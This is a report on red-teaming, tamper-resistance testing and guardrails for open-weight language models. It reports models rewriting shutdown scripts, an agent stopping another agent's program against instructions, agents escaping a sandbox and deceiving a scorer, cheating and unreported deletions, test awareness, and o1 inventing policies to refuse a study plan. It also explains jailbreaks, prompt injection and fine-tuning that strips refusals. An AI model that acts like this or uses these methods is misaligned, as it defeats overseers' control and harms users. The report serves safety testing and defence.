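Human experts are best at inventing new kinds of attack and at judging whether an answer would really help someone cause harm, but they are slow and expensive. Programs can try thousands of variations in many languages and settings, though they tend to stay close to the attacks they start from.

It therefore makes sense for experts to explore first. The team groups their successful attacks by why they worked, and a program generates variations within each group and runs them against every harm on the list. The team also runs adaptive attacks such as PAIR. Experts then read the results, because an automated search selects for whatever the judge model counts as a success and will exploit the judge's errors as well as those of the model being tested.

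The search should also include attacks on earlier versions of the model. FAR.AI reports in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that a public attack on DeepSeek V4 Pro's predecessor still worked on V4 Pro.

Contests can bring in a wider range of attackers than a company could hire. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan was offering $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking models from leading AI companies. Gray Swan keeps the models anonymous during its contests, so participants can't look up what has worked on a particular one. A developer can enter a model before release by running it on its own servers. Because contestants look for the easiest way to win a prize, a contest can supplement experts in a dangerous subject but not replace them.

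#### Long conversations and tools

The first safety training often covers only single requests, so the red team should spend much of its time on multi-turn conversations. Each message may be harmless while the replies together amount to harmful instructions, so testers need to grade the whole conversation.

OpenAI ran a harmless test of this kind, in which the system prompt told the model to act as a maths tutor and not reveal the answer, and a simulated pupil tried to trick it into doing so. GPT-4o withheld the answer 33% of the time and o1 95%. In another test, the system prompt told the model never to write a certain phrase, and a developer's message tried to trick it into writing the phrase. GPT-4o resisted 82% of the time and o1 only 70%. A model can therefore get better at resisting one kind of pressure while getting worse at resisting a very similar kind.

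A model that can use tools can do damage without writing anything harmful, so testers have to check which files it changed, which commands it ran and which messages it sent. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) describes 34 tests that the Chinese safety group Fangcun AI ran on agents using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017. In one long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere. A judge reading only the model's final message could easily miss this.

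Agents also read web pages, emails and documents that other people wrote, and an attacker can hide instructions in them, an attack called indirect prompt injection. The user's own request is harmless, so a test set of harmful requests will not reveal the weakness.

#### Reading the traces

Testers should read reasoning traces even when the final answer looks fine. OpenAI used GPT-4o to check the traces and answers from about 100,000 o1 responses for deception. It flagged 180 of them, or 0.17%. In 91 of those, o1 invented a policy and withheld something to comply with it. In one case, it refused to write a study plan for a university application because its reasoning wrongly treated this as cheating. A harmfulness judge would rate that refusal as safe, but the trace shows the mistake and its cause.

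The checker was 92% accurate on a small set of labelled examples. That is accurate enough to find traces to read, but not to show that deception is rare, because the share of traces flagged would also be very low if the checker missed many deceptive ones. The team should therefore also read a random sample of unflagged traces.

### Concordia AI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) is the most complete recent example of such an exercise on an open-weight model. DeepSeek commissioned the work from Concordia, a safety consultancy in Beijing, for a fee that was agreed in advance and did not depend on the results. Concordia designed and ran the tests and interpreted the findings, and DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto them.

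These are good terms, and the lack of any review by DeepSeek is particularly valuable, but they still let DeepSeek choose who tested the model and when. DeepSeek launched the model on August 13, and Concordia published its assessment in late November, more than three months later. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) notes that Tencent worked with Fangcun AI and another safety firm, Alice, to test its Hy4 model before release. Testing before release is much better for open weights because the developer can still fix what the testers find.

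Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) reports 36 tests in Concordia's 84-page assessment. Sixteen measured what the model could do, 13 measured how it tended to behave and seven measured how well it withstood attack. Concordia compared the model with its April predecessor, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0424, and with Z.AI's GLM 5.3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. The table summarises Concordia's findings in the five risk areas.

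| Risk area | Main finding |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Can help users find and exploit software flaws, but cannot complete an attack on a live target by itself |
| Biological risks | Beats human baselines on some benchmarks and may make some laboratory problems easier to solve |
| Chemical risks | Knows a lot of chemistry, but less about hazardous compounds than the best model tested |
| Harmful manipulation | Covert attempts are easier to spot than its predecessor's, but it is less likely than the other models to avoid persuasion on harmful topics |
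| Loss of control | Limited ability to copy or improve itself, or to act covertly for long, but sometimes interferes with shutdown |

In all five areas, the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open and closed models. It was also much safer than the April version. But Concordia warns that lower capability does not necessarily mean lower risk in use, because the model's safeguards are weak under deliberate attack.

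#### What attacks and guardrails changed

Jailbreaks that adapted to the model's replies lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the risk area. Judging how much protection remained also requires the final scores, because a 50-point drop could take a model from 95 to 45 or from 60 to 10.

Guardrails raised scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biological risks. Attacks had lowered scores by at least about 40 points in every area, so the area with the smallest gain recovered less than half of its loss. For biological risks, where the loss was at most about 65 points, guardrails restored at least roughly 70% of it. These estimates assume that Concordia measured the losses without guardrails and used the same scale for both sets of figures.

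The model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models with guardrails on, but it broke safety rules much more often without them. The guarded result applies to companies using a guarded service, while the unguarded result applies to anyone who downloads the weights and runs them without a filter. A developer releasing weights should therefore treat the unguarded result as the main one.

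Concordia tested the model only through an API, a connection to a copy running on someone else's servers. It did not alter the weights or examine the model's internal states. People who download the model can do both, so these results probably underestimate what a capable attacker could achieve.

#### Interfering with shutdown

In the shutdown tests, the model had access to the script that would switch it off. It rewrote the script to avoid being shut down in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with guardrails.

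Fangcun's tests of the newer V4.1 Flash model help to interpret this. After a warning that shutdown was imminent, that model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, but in only 2% when its instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown. The two groups tested different models in different ways, so the similarity between 40% and 39% may be a coincidence. But the drop to 2% suggests that much of the interference comes from a model trying to finish its task when nobody has told it that shutdown takes priority. Fangcun's researchers similarly wrote that "its drive to finish the job can still override caution".

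If they are right, a clear instruction is an easy and effective precaution, but it is a weak one for open-weight models because whoever runs the model writes the instructions. The remaining 2% of cases are more serious because the model violated a direct instruction.

### What can mislead the testers

#### Models that recognise a test

A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. Concordia often saw signs of this on two benchmarks, Agentic-Misalignment and Shutdown-Resistance, and advises interpreting the results cautiously. Fangcun gave the same warning about V4.1 Flash. The problem may be growing, as AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* news page carried a report in early December 2026 that OpenAI's newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers.

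The true failure rate could be higher or lower than the measured 40%, because a model that recognises a test may behave better or worse than it otherwise would. Better behaviour is plausible when the test involves requests for dangerous information. In an artificial shutdown scenario, however, a model might treat the script as part of a puzzle and rewrite it because nothing real seems to be at stake.

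A developer can roughly estimate how suspecting a test affects the model's behavior by separating the runs in which the trace mentions a possible test. In an invented example, a model interferes with shutdown in 60 of 200 runs (30%). It does so in 18 of the 120 runs whose traces mention a test (15%) and in 42 of the other 80 (52.5%). The overall rate would then greatly understate how often the model interferes when its trace shows no suspicion.

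This comparison is imperfect because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, and the scenarios that make it suspicious may differ from the rest in other ways. It is better to run the same scenario twice, changing only the details that make it look artificial, such as placeholder names or a nearly empty file system. A developer with access to the weights could also look for an internal direction that tracks the model's awareness of being tested, as Yong and Bach did for perceived harmfulness, and measure how weakening it changes the model's behaviour.

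#### Questions the model has already seen

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions, or close copies, were in the model's training data. Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is on capability tests, and it can make a model look safer than it is on safety tests because the model may have learned to refuse those particular requests.

Concordia lists contamination checks among its methods but gives no results for them in its published summary. This omission matters most for the biological benchmarks, where a score above a human baseline would mean much less if the model had been trained on the questions. Developers can check for this more easily than outsiders because they can search their own training data. They can also write new questions of the same kind and difficulty and see whether the score drops. Gray Swan tries to prevent contamination by keeping its benchmark questions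 private, but outsiders then cannot check them for mistakes.

#### Shortcuts and refusals

A model can also pass a test without doing the task. Concordia saw some tendency in V4 Pro to search directly for answers or exploit weaknesses in the test environment. It found few outright shortcuts but considers the tendency worth watching. Shortcuts distort capability scores, and they are also evidence about safety because an agent might use the same methods in real work.

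*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitGym escaped their offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Anyone testing a model's hacking ability needs to contain the test as carefully as the model, and to have someone watching who can stop the test.

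Refusals cause the opposite error. If a model declines part of a dangerous-capability test, its score will be too low, and the developer will underestimate what it can do once someone gets past the refusals. Concordia checked its logs for refusals as well as for shortcuts and signs of awareness. Developers should do the same and count refusals separately from wrong answers.

### How often agents cheat at ordinary tasks

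Gray Swan launched its tracker on December 1, 2026, with 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, or cheating, by agents doing ordinary tasks. The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

Whitehead (2026) says in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that the tracker found open models fared worst. The cheating rates Faisal reports are less clear-cut.

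| Models | Weights | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | Closed | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Open | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | Closed | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 62.8% |

The open-weight models cheated far more than the best closed ones, but the two worst results came from closed models, and the best open-weight model did slightly better than the worst Gemini 4 model. The results do not show that open models as a group are the weakest agents, because they cover only four open-weight models and have wide error ranges (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5).

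Differences in training are a more likely explanation than whether a company publishes the weights. Google's models are all closed, yet they ranged from 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. The ranking also changes from test to test. Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, while attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time.

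Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers and is working with Nvidia on 12 more benchmarks. Nvidia's model did poorly in the tests, which is some reassurance that this work has not influenced the scores.

The cheating test covers a failure that refusal training hardly addresses, since none of the test's tasks is harmful. Developers should run it before and after safety tuning, particularly if they use reinforcement learning. Faisal cites research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misalignment.

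### Grading the failures and retraining

A red team may find thousands of successful attacks, and the developer has to decide which matter most. A scale from 1 to 4 is usually enough. A response might score 1 if it breaks a rule but helps nobody, 2 if it gives accurate but general information, 3 if it solves a specific problem for the attacker, and 4 if it provides most of a workable plan. Subject experts should grade anything that might score 3 or 4, because a fluent answer can contain errors that make it useless.

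The developer should report how many failures reached each level for each harm, together with the skill and effort each attack required. An average severity score would be misleading, because one serious failure among a thousand rude jokes would barely change it. Skill and effort matter because a level 3 failure that any user can repeat in one message may be more urgent than a level 4 failure that took a specialist three weeks to produce.

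The developer turns each successful attack into a training example by pairing it with a better response and, as in the first round, adds harmless requests in a similar style. For an agent, the better response might continue the legitimate part of the task and decline the harmful part.

Before retraining, the team should set aside entire families of attack for testing. If it splits the attacks at random, the test set will contain slight variations of the training examples, and the model can pass by memorising specific tricks. Suppose that attacks in the training families succeed 60% of the time before retraining and 4% afterwards, while those in the families set aside go from 55% to 45%. The model has mostly learned to block the kinds of attack it was trained on. If the success rate for the families set aside also fell to around 10%, that would be much better evidence of general improvement.

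A team that has not seen the training examples should then attack the new version. The developer should also repeat the original baseline, the over-refusal tests, the reasoning tests and every old attack, because retraining can undo earlier gains and even a little bad data can do damage. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports that contaminating 1% to 5% of the data made models dishonest in unrelated areas.

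The last round of red-teaming should use exactly the weights the developer plans to release. OpenAI's outside red-teamers tested a near-final version of o1, and OpenAI judged that the results still applied because the later changes were small. That may be reasonable for a closed model, which the company can withdraw, but it is riskier for open weights. The Olmo 3 results also showed that safety can change in the final stages of training.

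### When to stop

The developer should write its stopping rule before testing starts, because after weeks of work, a few days without new failures can easily look like success. A good rule specifies how many serious failures are acceptable, how thoroughly the team must search, and when further retraining is no longer worthwhile.

For the most severe harms, the first part might require that no attacker in the plan gets a level 4 response within budget. As with a benchmark, finding no such responses doesn't prove that none are possible. If 20 independent expert campaigns all fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate for such campaigns is still about 14% (1 − 0.05^(1/20)). The developer should report that limit along with the absence of successful campaigns.

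To judge whether the search has been thorough, the team can use a standard estimate from statistics, known as Good–Turing:

Chance that the next success is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ total successes

If a team has recorded 200 successful attacks from 30 families, and 12 of those families have appeared only once, the chance that the next successful attack will belong to a new family is about 6%. If 40 of the 200 attacks were each the only one in their family, the chance would be 20%, and the team should keep looking. The estimate applies only while people keep searching in the same way, so the team has to start counting again when a new expert joins or someone publishes a new method. The team should also count only attacks that people devised, because thousands of automatic variations on one idea would make the search look almost complete.

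Retraining has reached its limit when the success rate of attacks from unseen families stops falling, or when each further reduction makes the model refuse too many harmless requests. The developer may still be far from its target at that point, but more attack attempts will only give a more precise measurement of the weakness. If serious failures remain, the developer should consider protections outside the model or keep the weights private.

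## Testing what others could do by modifying the weights

Red-teaming tests a model as its developer built it. Anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further, and a small amount of extra training can remove the refusals that the red team tested. Before release, the developer therefore also has to find out how dangerous the model could become if someone modified it for harmful use.

### Why refusals can be trained out again

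Safety tuning mostly leaves a model's dangerous knowledge in place. According to earlier research cited in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuning is a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities, and later fine-tuning can undo it. Training on a handful of harmful examples can be enough to do this.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how widely this applies. They applied nine kinds of modification to each of 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, including five that other researchers had hardened against tampering. For each combination of model and modification, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its MMLU-Pro score. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 on StrongREJECT.

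All 21 models ended up above 0.74. The ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.93 in a smaller trial, so size offered no protection. These results are more worrying because of the limit on how much ability a model could lose. Without that limit, one attack cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%, and a model that agrees to everything but knows very little would be of little use to a criminal.

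Removing refusals exposes the knowledge already in a model's weights. A better-equipped attacker could also train the model further on a dangerous subject, so the developer needs to test for both.

### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b in this way before releasing it in August 2025. The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They gave themselves the same advantages, including OpenAI's own reinforcement learning software.

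The threshold came from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model needs extra safeguards against severe harm. A model has "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. Wallace and colleagues tested biology and cybersecurity but not the framework's third category, AI self-improvement, because the model was far from High there and a little more training was unlikely to raise it to that level.

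They first trained the model until it refused almost no harmful requests, without losing general ability. For biology, they then trained it to answer specialist questions and use a web browser. For cybersecurity, they used 264 capture-the-flag exercises, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable software to find a hidden code.

They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had already judged below High, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The table shows how the biology version did on four tests.

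| Test | Against o3 | Against open-weight models | Against human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions about creating biological threats | Worse | About the same as all three | Better |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 | Below the experts' consensus |
| Errors in published lab protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 | Worse |
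| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | Worse | Better than all three | Worse |

On the first test, the release candidate scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified version outscored the experts. A developer who had tested only the release candidate would have learned nothing about its underlying ability. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran further tests and found that the modified model scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528.

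The cybersecurity training achieved much less. OpenAI reports that the modified model came within three percentage points of o3 on professional-level exercises, but no model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. Removing refusals could not help because gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as managing time badly or giving up too early, and training on more hacking exercises did not fix them.

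OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews such tests, concluded that the modified model did not reach High in either domain. Wallace and colleagues judged that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of open-weight models but would not significantly advance them. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

Outside experts from SecureBio and the evaluation group METR, together with the researcher Daniel Kang, reviewed the method. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 they marked as urgent. In response, it added training data on debugging protocols and a new test that the model could not have seen. It did not adopt a recommendation to use stronger agent software in every evaluation. The review was a useful check on the method, although the reviewers worked from an early draft, some unpublished details and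 a one-hour discussion.

#### What the test cannot rule out

Failing to make a model dangerous does not prove that nobody else could. Wallace and colleagues had fairly little training data, with no examples of attacks on previously unknown flaws in real software, and they gave the model only simple tools. They also did not try putting back the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out before pretraining. Most of the biology tests used harmless stand-ins for the steps an attacker would need, so their scores are only indirect evidence about a real attack.

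Repeated attempts could also make up for some of a model's lack of skill. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve three-quarters of the professional-level exercises. That many attempts on a live system would probably attract attention, but someone using a private computer to search public code for flaws could make them unnoticed.

The comparison with other open-weight models can overstate risk in one way and understate it in another. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other models for harm, so they probably understated the harmful capabilities already available and overstated what gpt-oss added. But if developers compare each new model only with the last, a series of small improvements can take open-weight models past the High threshold without any single release looking like a significant advance. Wallace and colleagues also warn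 of this risk, which is a good reason to keep an absolute threshold as well as a relative one.

The results also become outdated, because attackers can apply new methods to weights that have already been released. Newer models are also quickly becoming more capable. In 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could finish a simulated network attack. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a different simulation. A developer should not assume that a newer model would pass just because gpt-oss did.

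### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Removing a model's refusals will not expose dangerous knowledge that the model never learned. OpenAI took a limited step in this direction with gpt-oss by filtering some hazardous material out of its training data and roughly halving several biology datasets. This seems to have made little difference. After refusals were removed from both gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed model trained without the halving, their relative performance in biology was about what their general abilities would predict.

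O'Brien and colleagues filtered much more aggressively. They compiled a list of terms associated with biological threats and flagged every document that contained at least two. In their strictest version, they removed all flagged documents, about 8% of the pretraining set. In another version, a small classifier restored some of the harmless documents late in training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

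They then trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering, on 550 billion tokens each. To measure dangerous knowledge, they used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original set, so they removed the questions that models could guess and also tested models without showing them the options. The filtered models did no better than chance without the options, and filtering did not reduce their general knowledge.

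The filtered models also substantially resisted being taught the missing material, through as many as 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens. That is more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best defences added after pretraining had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid a competing defence.

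#### How much protection filtering buys

Running ten thousand steps is cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands. They argue that finding suitable data is harder, since WMDP's creators spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble.

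Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein properties. This filtering worked better as the models grew, but fine-tuning on the missing sequences, which came from a public database, restored the lost performance for at most about $80, even in the largest model. Filtering is therefore likely to protect a model longest when the missing material is rare, secret or difficult to recognise, and to add little protection when anyone can download it.

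A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and supplied a passage containing the answer to each. The filtered models did well, which matters for reasoning models that can search the web. Adding circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen subjects, stopped them from using the passages. But no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages. This weakness is more serious when the model can combine several documents into something the attacker couldn't work out alone than when the passage already contains everything the attacker needs.

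The evidence concerns factual knowledge and comes from fairly weak models without instruction training, tested on multiple-choice questions. As Casper and colleagues noted, filtering does not seem to build lasting refusals. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data, but this worked no better than filtering alone.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also favours filtering data before pretraining, because safeguards added later are still weak. It suggests that a developer could teach the removed material back to a model fairly efficiently, which would allow a separate version for trusted users. But a developer whose model has already finished pretraining would have to pretrain again on the filtered data.

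### Moonshot's removal of security data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer can still filter the data used in later training, as Moonshot AI did for Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Moonshot's Kimi announcement describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily as Moonshot increased this training. The company traced the rise to security material in the general data used between pretraining and post-training, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

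Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the software run code the model chose. Moonshot has not published the test, but *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports four scores. The last column shows how many each model would have solved if the test had 21 tasks.

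| Model | Tasks solved | Equivalent out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the data removal | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

All four percentages are consistent with a test of 21 tasks. The number could also be 42 or another multiple, but if it is 21, removing the data lowered the model's score by only two tasks, which could easily be chance. The improvement over K3 is far too large to be chance.

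Even if the reported difference is accurate, the released model kept most of its new ability. The unfiltered build gained 57.2 percentage points over K3, and removing the data reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. This is most likely because hacking draws heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot deliberately preserved. Casper and colleagues had listed as an open question whether filtering can limit hacking without harming defensive security work. This result suggests that removing explicitly security-related data late in training is not enough.

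Moonshot deserves credit for building both versions and publishing the comparison, which few developers do. This comparison is better evidence about the effect of filtering than one with K3 would have been, because K3.1 Pro also had far more training than K3. But the scores only cover the two builds as Moonshot trained them, and do not show how quickly someone could train the missing skills into the released model. An attacker would have only a small gap to close, and hacking exercises with worked solutions are easy to find online. K3.1 Pro also started from K3, so it presumably kept whatever security skills K3 had.

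K3.1 Pro scored 81% on flaws that were already known, and it had a hint, so the score does not mean that it could break into 81% of real systems. Outsiders can now run their own tests on the released weights, but they would need the unfiltered build to check how much the filtering achieved.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The company argues that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, and that hacking ability should spread gradually. It also expects open weights to help defenders, particularly organisations with old software that few people check. Regulation may also have influenced Moonshot, since China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools the week before.

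The argument about defenders is reasonable, but closed models are a poor reference point for the risk of an open release because their developers can still act against misuse. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash is a better comparison because it is also open. By Moonshot's figures, the unfiltered build would have been better than DeepSeek's model at exploiting flaws, and the released build is slightly worse. This supports the claim that the release added little to what was already available, but the evidence is limited because it comes from one small private test.

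### Training models to resist tampering

Some researchers leave the knowledge in the model and try to make its refusals harder to remove. Hossain and colleagues applied seven published defences of this kind to three models of about 8 billion parameters, then attacked the defended models. None of the defences withstood all the attacks while preserving the model's abilities.

The best-known defence, TAR, trains a model against simulated tampering. On one Llama model, it lowered average harmfulness after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79, but it had no effect on the other two models. TAR's creators had published their own version of the Llama model, which resisted the worst attack somewhat better but scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, and some came from answers in the wrong format.

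The defences did better against a much weaker attack that used few training steps and mostly harmless data. After Hossain and colleagues adjusted its settings, a defence called Booster cut the harmfulness of the attacked Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, every model still had a harmfulness of 0.82 or higher, even with the adjusted defences. Such training might help a company that accidentally includes harmful data when fine-tuning a model on its own data, but it would not stop a determined attacker.

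*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that fine-tuning defences which leave harmful knowledge in the model remain vulnerable to simpler attacks that involve no training. A developer who tests only against fine-tuning could therefore badly overestimate a defence.

The most promising recent result, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), combines filtering with active suppression. Glarou and Jaggi used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed the documents with the most medical content from the pretraining data. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed documents for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They measured resistance by counting how many tokens of medical research an attacker would need to make each model match an unfiltered one. The table gives the results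 in millions of tokens.

| Model size (parameters) | Filtering documents | Filtering, then unlearning after pretraining | Filtering individual tokens | Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

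Unlearning, which tries to erase a subject from a finished model, added little to filtering. Suppression during pretraining increased the resources needed for an attack about threefold in the smallest model and twentyfold in the largest. It barely affected general ability, although knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine, declined slightly more in the largest model than with document filtering alone.

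The protection is still small in absolute terms. Two million tokens is about 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data, and anyone equipped to fine-tune a model could train on that many quickly. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack well beyond two million tokens, the suppressed model lost its advantage over token filtering on medical test questions. The best reason for optimism is that resistance grew with model size. If that trend continued, tampering with a large model might become expensive enough to deter some attackers, but nobody can tell from experiments that stop at one billion parameters.

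## Guardrails and documentation to release with the model

Many people who run an open-weight model do not want to tamper with it, but some, such as a school or a small company, may not know where the model fails or how to filter its output. A developer releasing a partly safety-tuned model can help them by publishing guardrails and documentation with the weights.

| Item | What it can do | What it cannot do |
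|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Set the model's role and limits at almost no cost | Withstand much pressure, or survive a user who deletes it |
| Guard model with a written policy | Block harmful requests and answers that the model lets through | Catch everything, or help anyone who doesn't run it |
| Tool settings | Keep an agent away from files and accounts it doesn't need | Prevent harmful text |
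| Safety test set | Let operators check whether their own fine-tuning has weakened refusals | Reveal kinds of failure that the tests don't cover |
| Model card | Warn operators about known failures | Change how the model behaves |

### From request to answer in a guarded service

Suppose the school's homework tutor can now look up assignments and email teachers. A pupil's message first goes to a small, fast classifier, which passes it, blocks it or sends it to a slower guard model for closer review. The classifier should also receive the earlier messages, since a pupil can spread a forbidden request over several messages.

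If the message passes, the tutor model receives it along with the school's system prompt and begins its reasoning trace. When the model tries to use a tool, ordinary software checks whether that use is allowed. The school might let the tutor read assignments but not the answer key, and require the pupil to approve each email. These permissions don't depend on the model's judgement, so a prompt that manipulates the model can't change them. The service should also check whatever a tool returns, because a web page or email can contain hidden instructions.

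A second check covers the model's output, where a filter with its own access to the answer key can block replies that match it. Even if the service hides the reasoning trace from pupils, checking it may reveal a harmful plan before the model acts on it. Guard models tend to be less accurate on traces than on answers, so a clean result on a trace is weaker evidence of safety. If the service displays text as the model writes it, a pupil may read the answer before the filter has finished.

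### How gpt-oss-safeguard applies a written policy

A traditional safety classifier is trained on thousands of labelled examples, without the policy behind the labels, so changing a rule means retraining it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight reasoning models, released in October 2025, that take the policy as an input. The operator gives the model a policy and a piece of text, and the model returns a label with its reasoning, so the operator can change a rule by editing the policy.

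OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends that a policy contain instructions, definitions, criteria for what is and isn't allowed, and examples close to the borderline. A short, invented policy for the tutor might be:

> Label the tutor's message 1 if it breaks this policy and 0 if it does not. A graded question is any question on the current assignment list. A message breaks the policy if it gives the final answer to a graded question, including inside a story or a translation. Hints and worked examples with different numbers are allowed. "Try dividing both sides by 3" is 0. "In the play, the teacher reads out that question four is 12" is 1.

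The guide suggests 400 to 600 tokens per policy, although the model can handle about 10,000. Operators can put several policies in one prompt, but OpenAI found that each addition slightly lowers accuracy. Operators can also start from a ready-made policy, such as the teen safety policies in OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

The table shows the test results from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). Safety Reasoner is the company's internal version. The last two columns are F1 scores.

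| Model | Correct on every policy | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The first column understates accuracy on individual policies, because a model got credit for a text only if it was right about every policy in the prompt. If errors on different policies were independent, 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy per policy with five policies, or 93% with ten. OpenAI does not give the number of policies. The smaller model did about as well as the larger one on the other two tests, so many operators could probably use it. But an F1 score doesn't separate false alarms from misses, and operators need to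 know how often each occurs.

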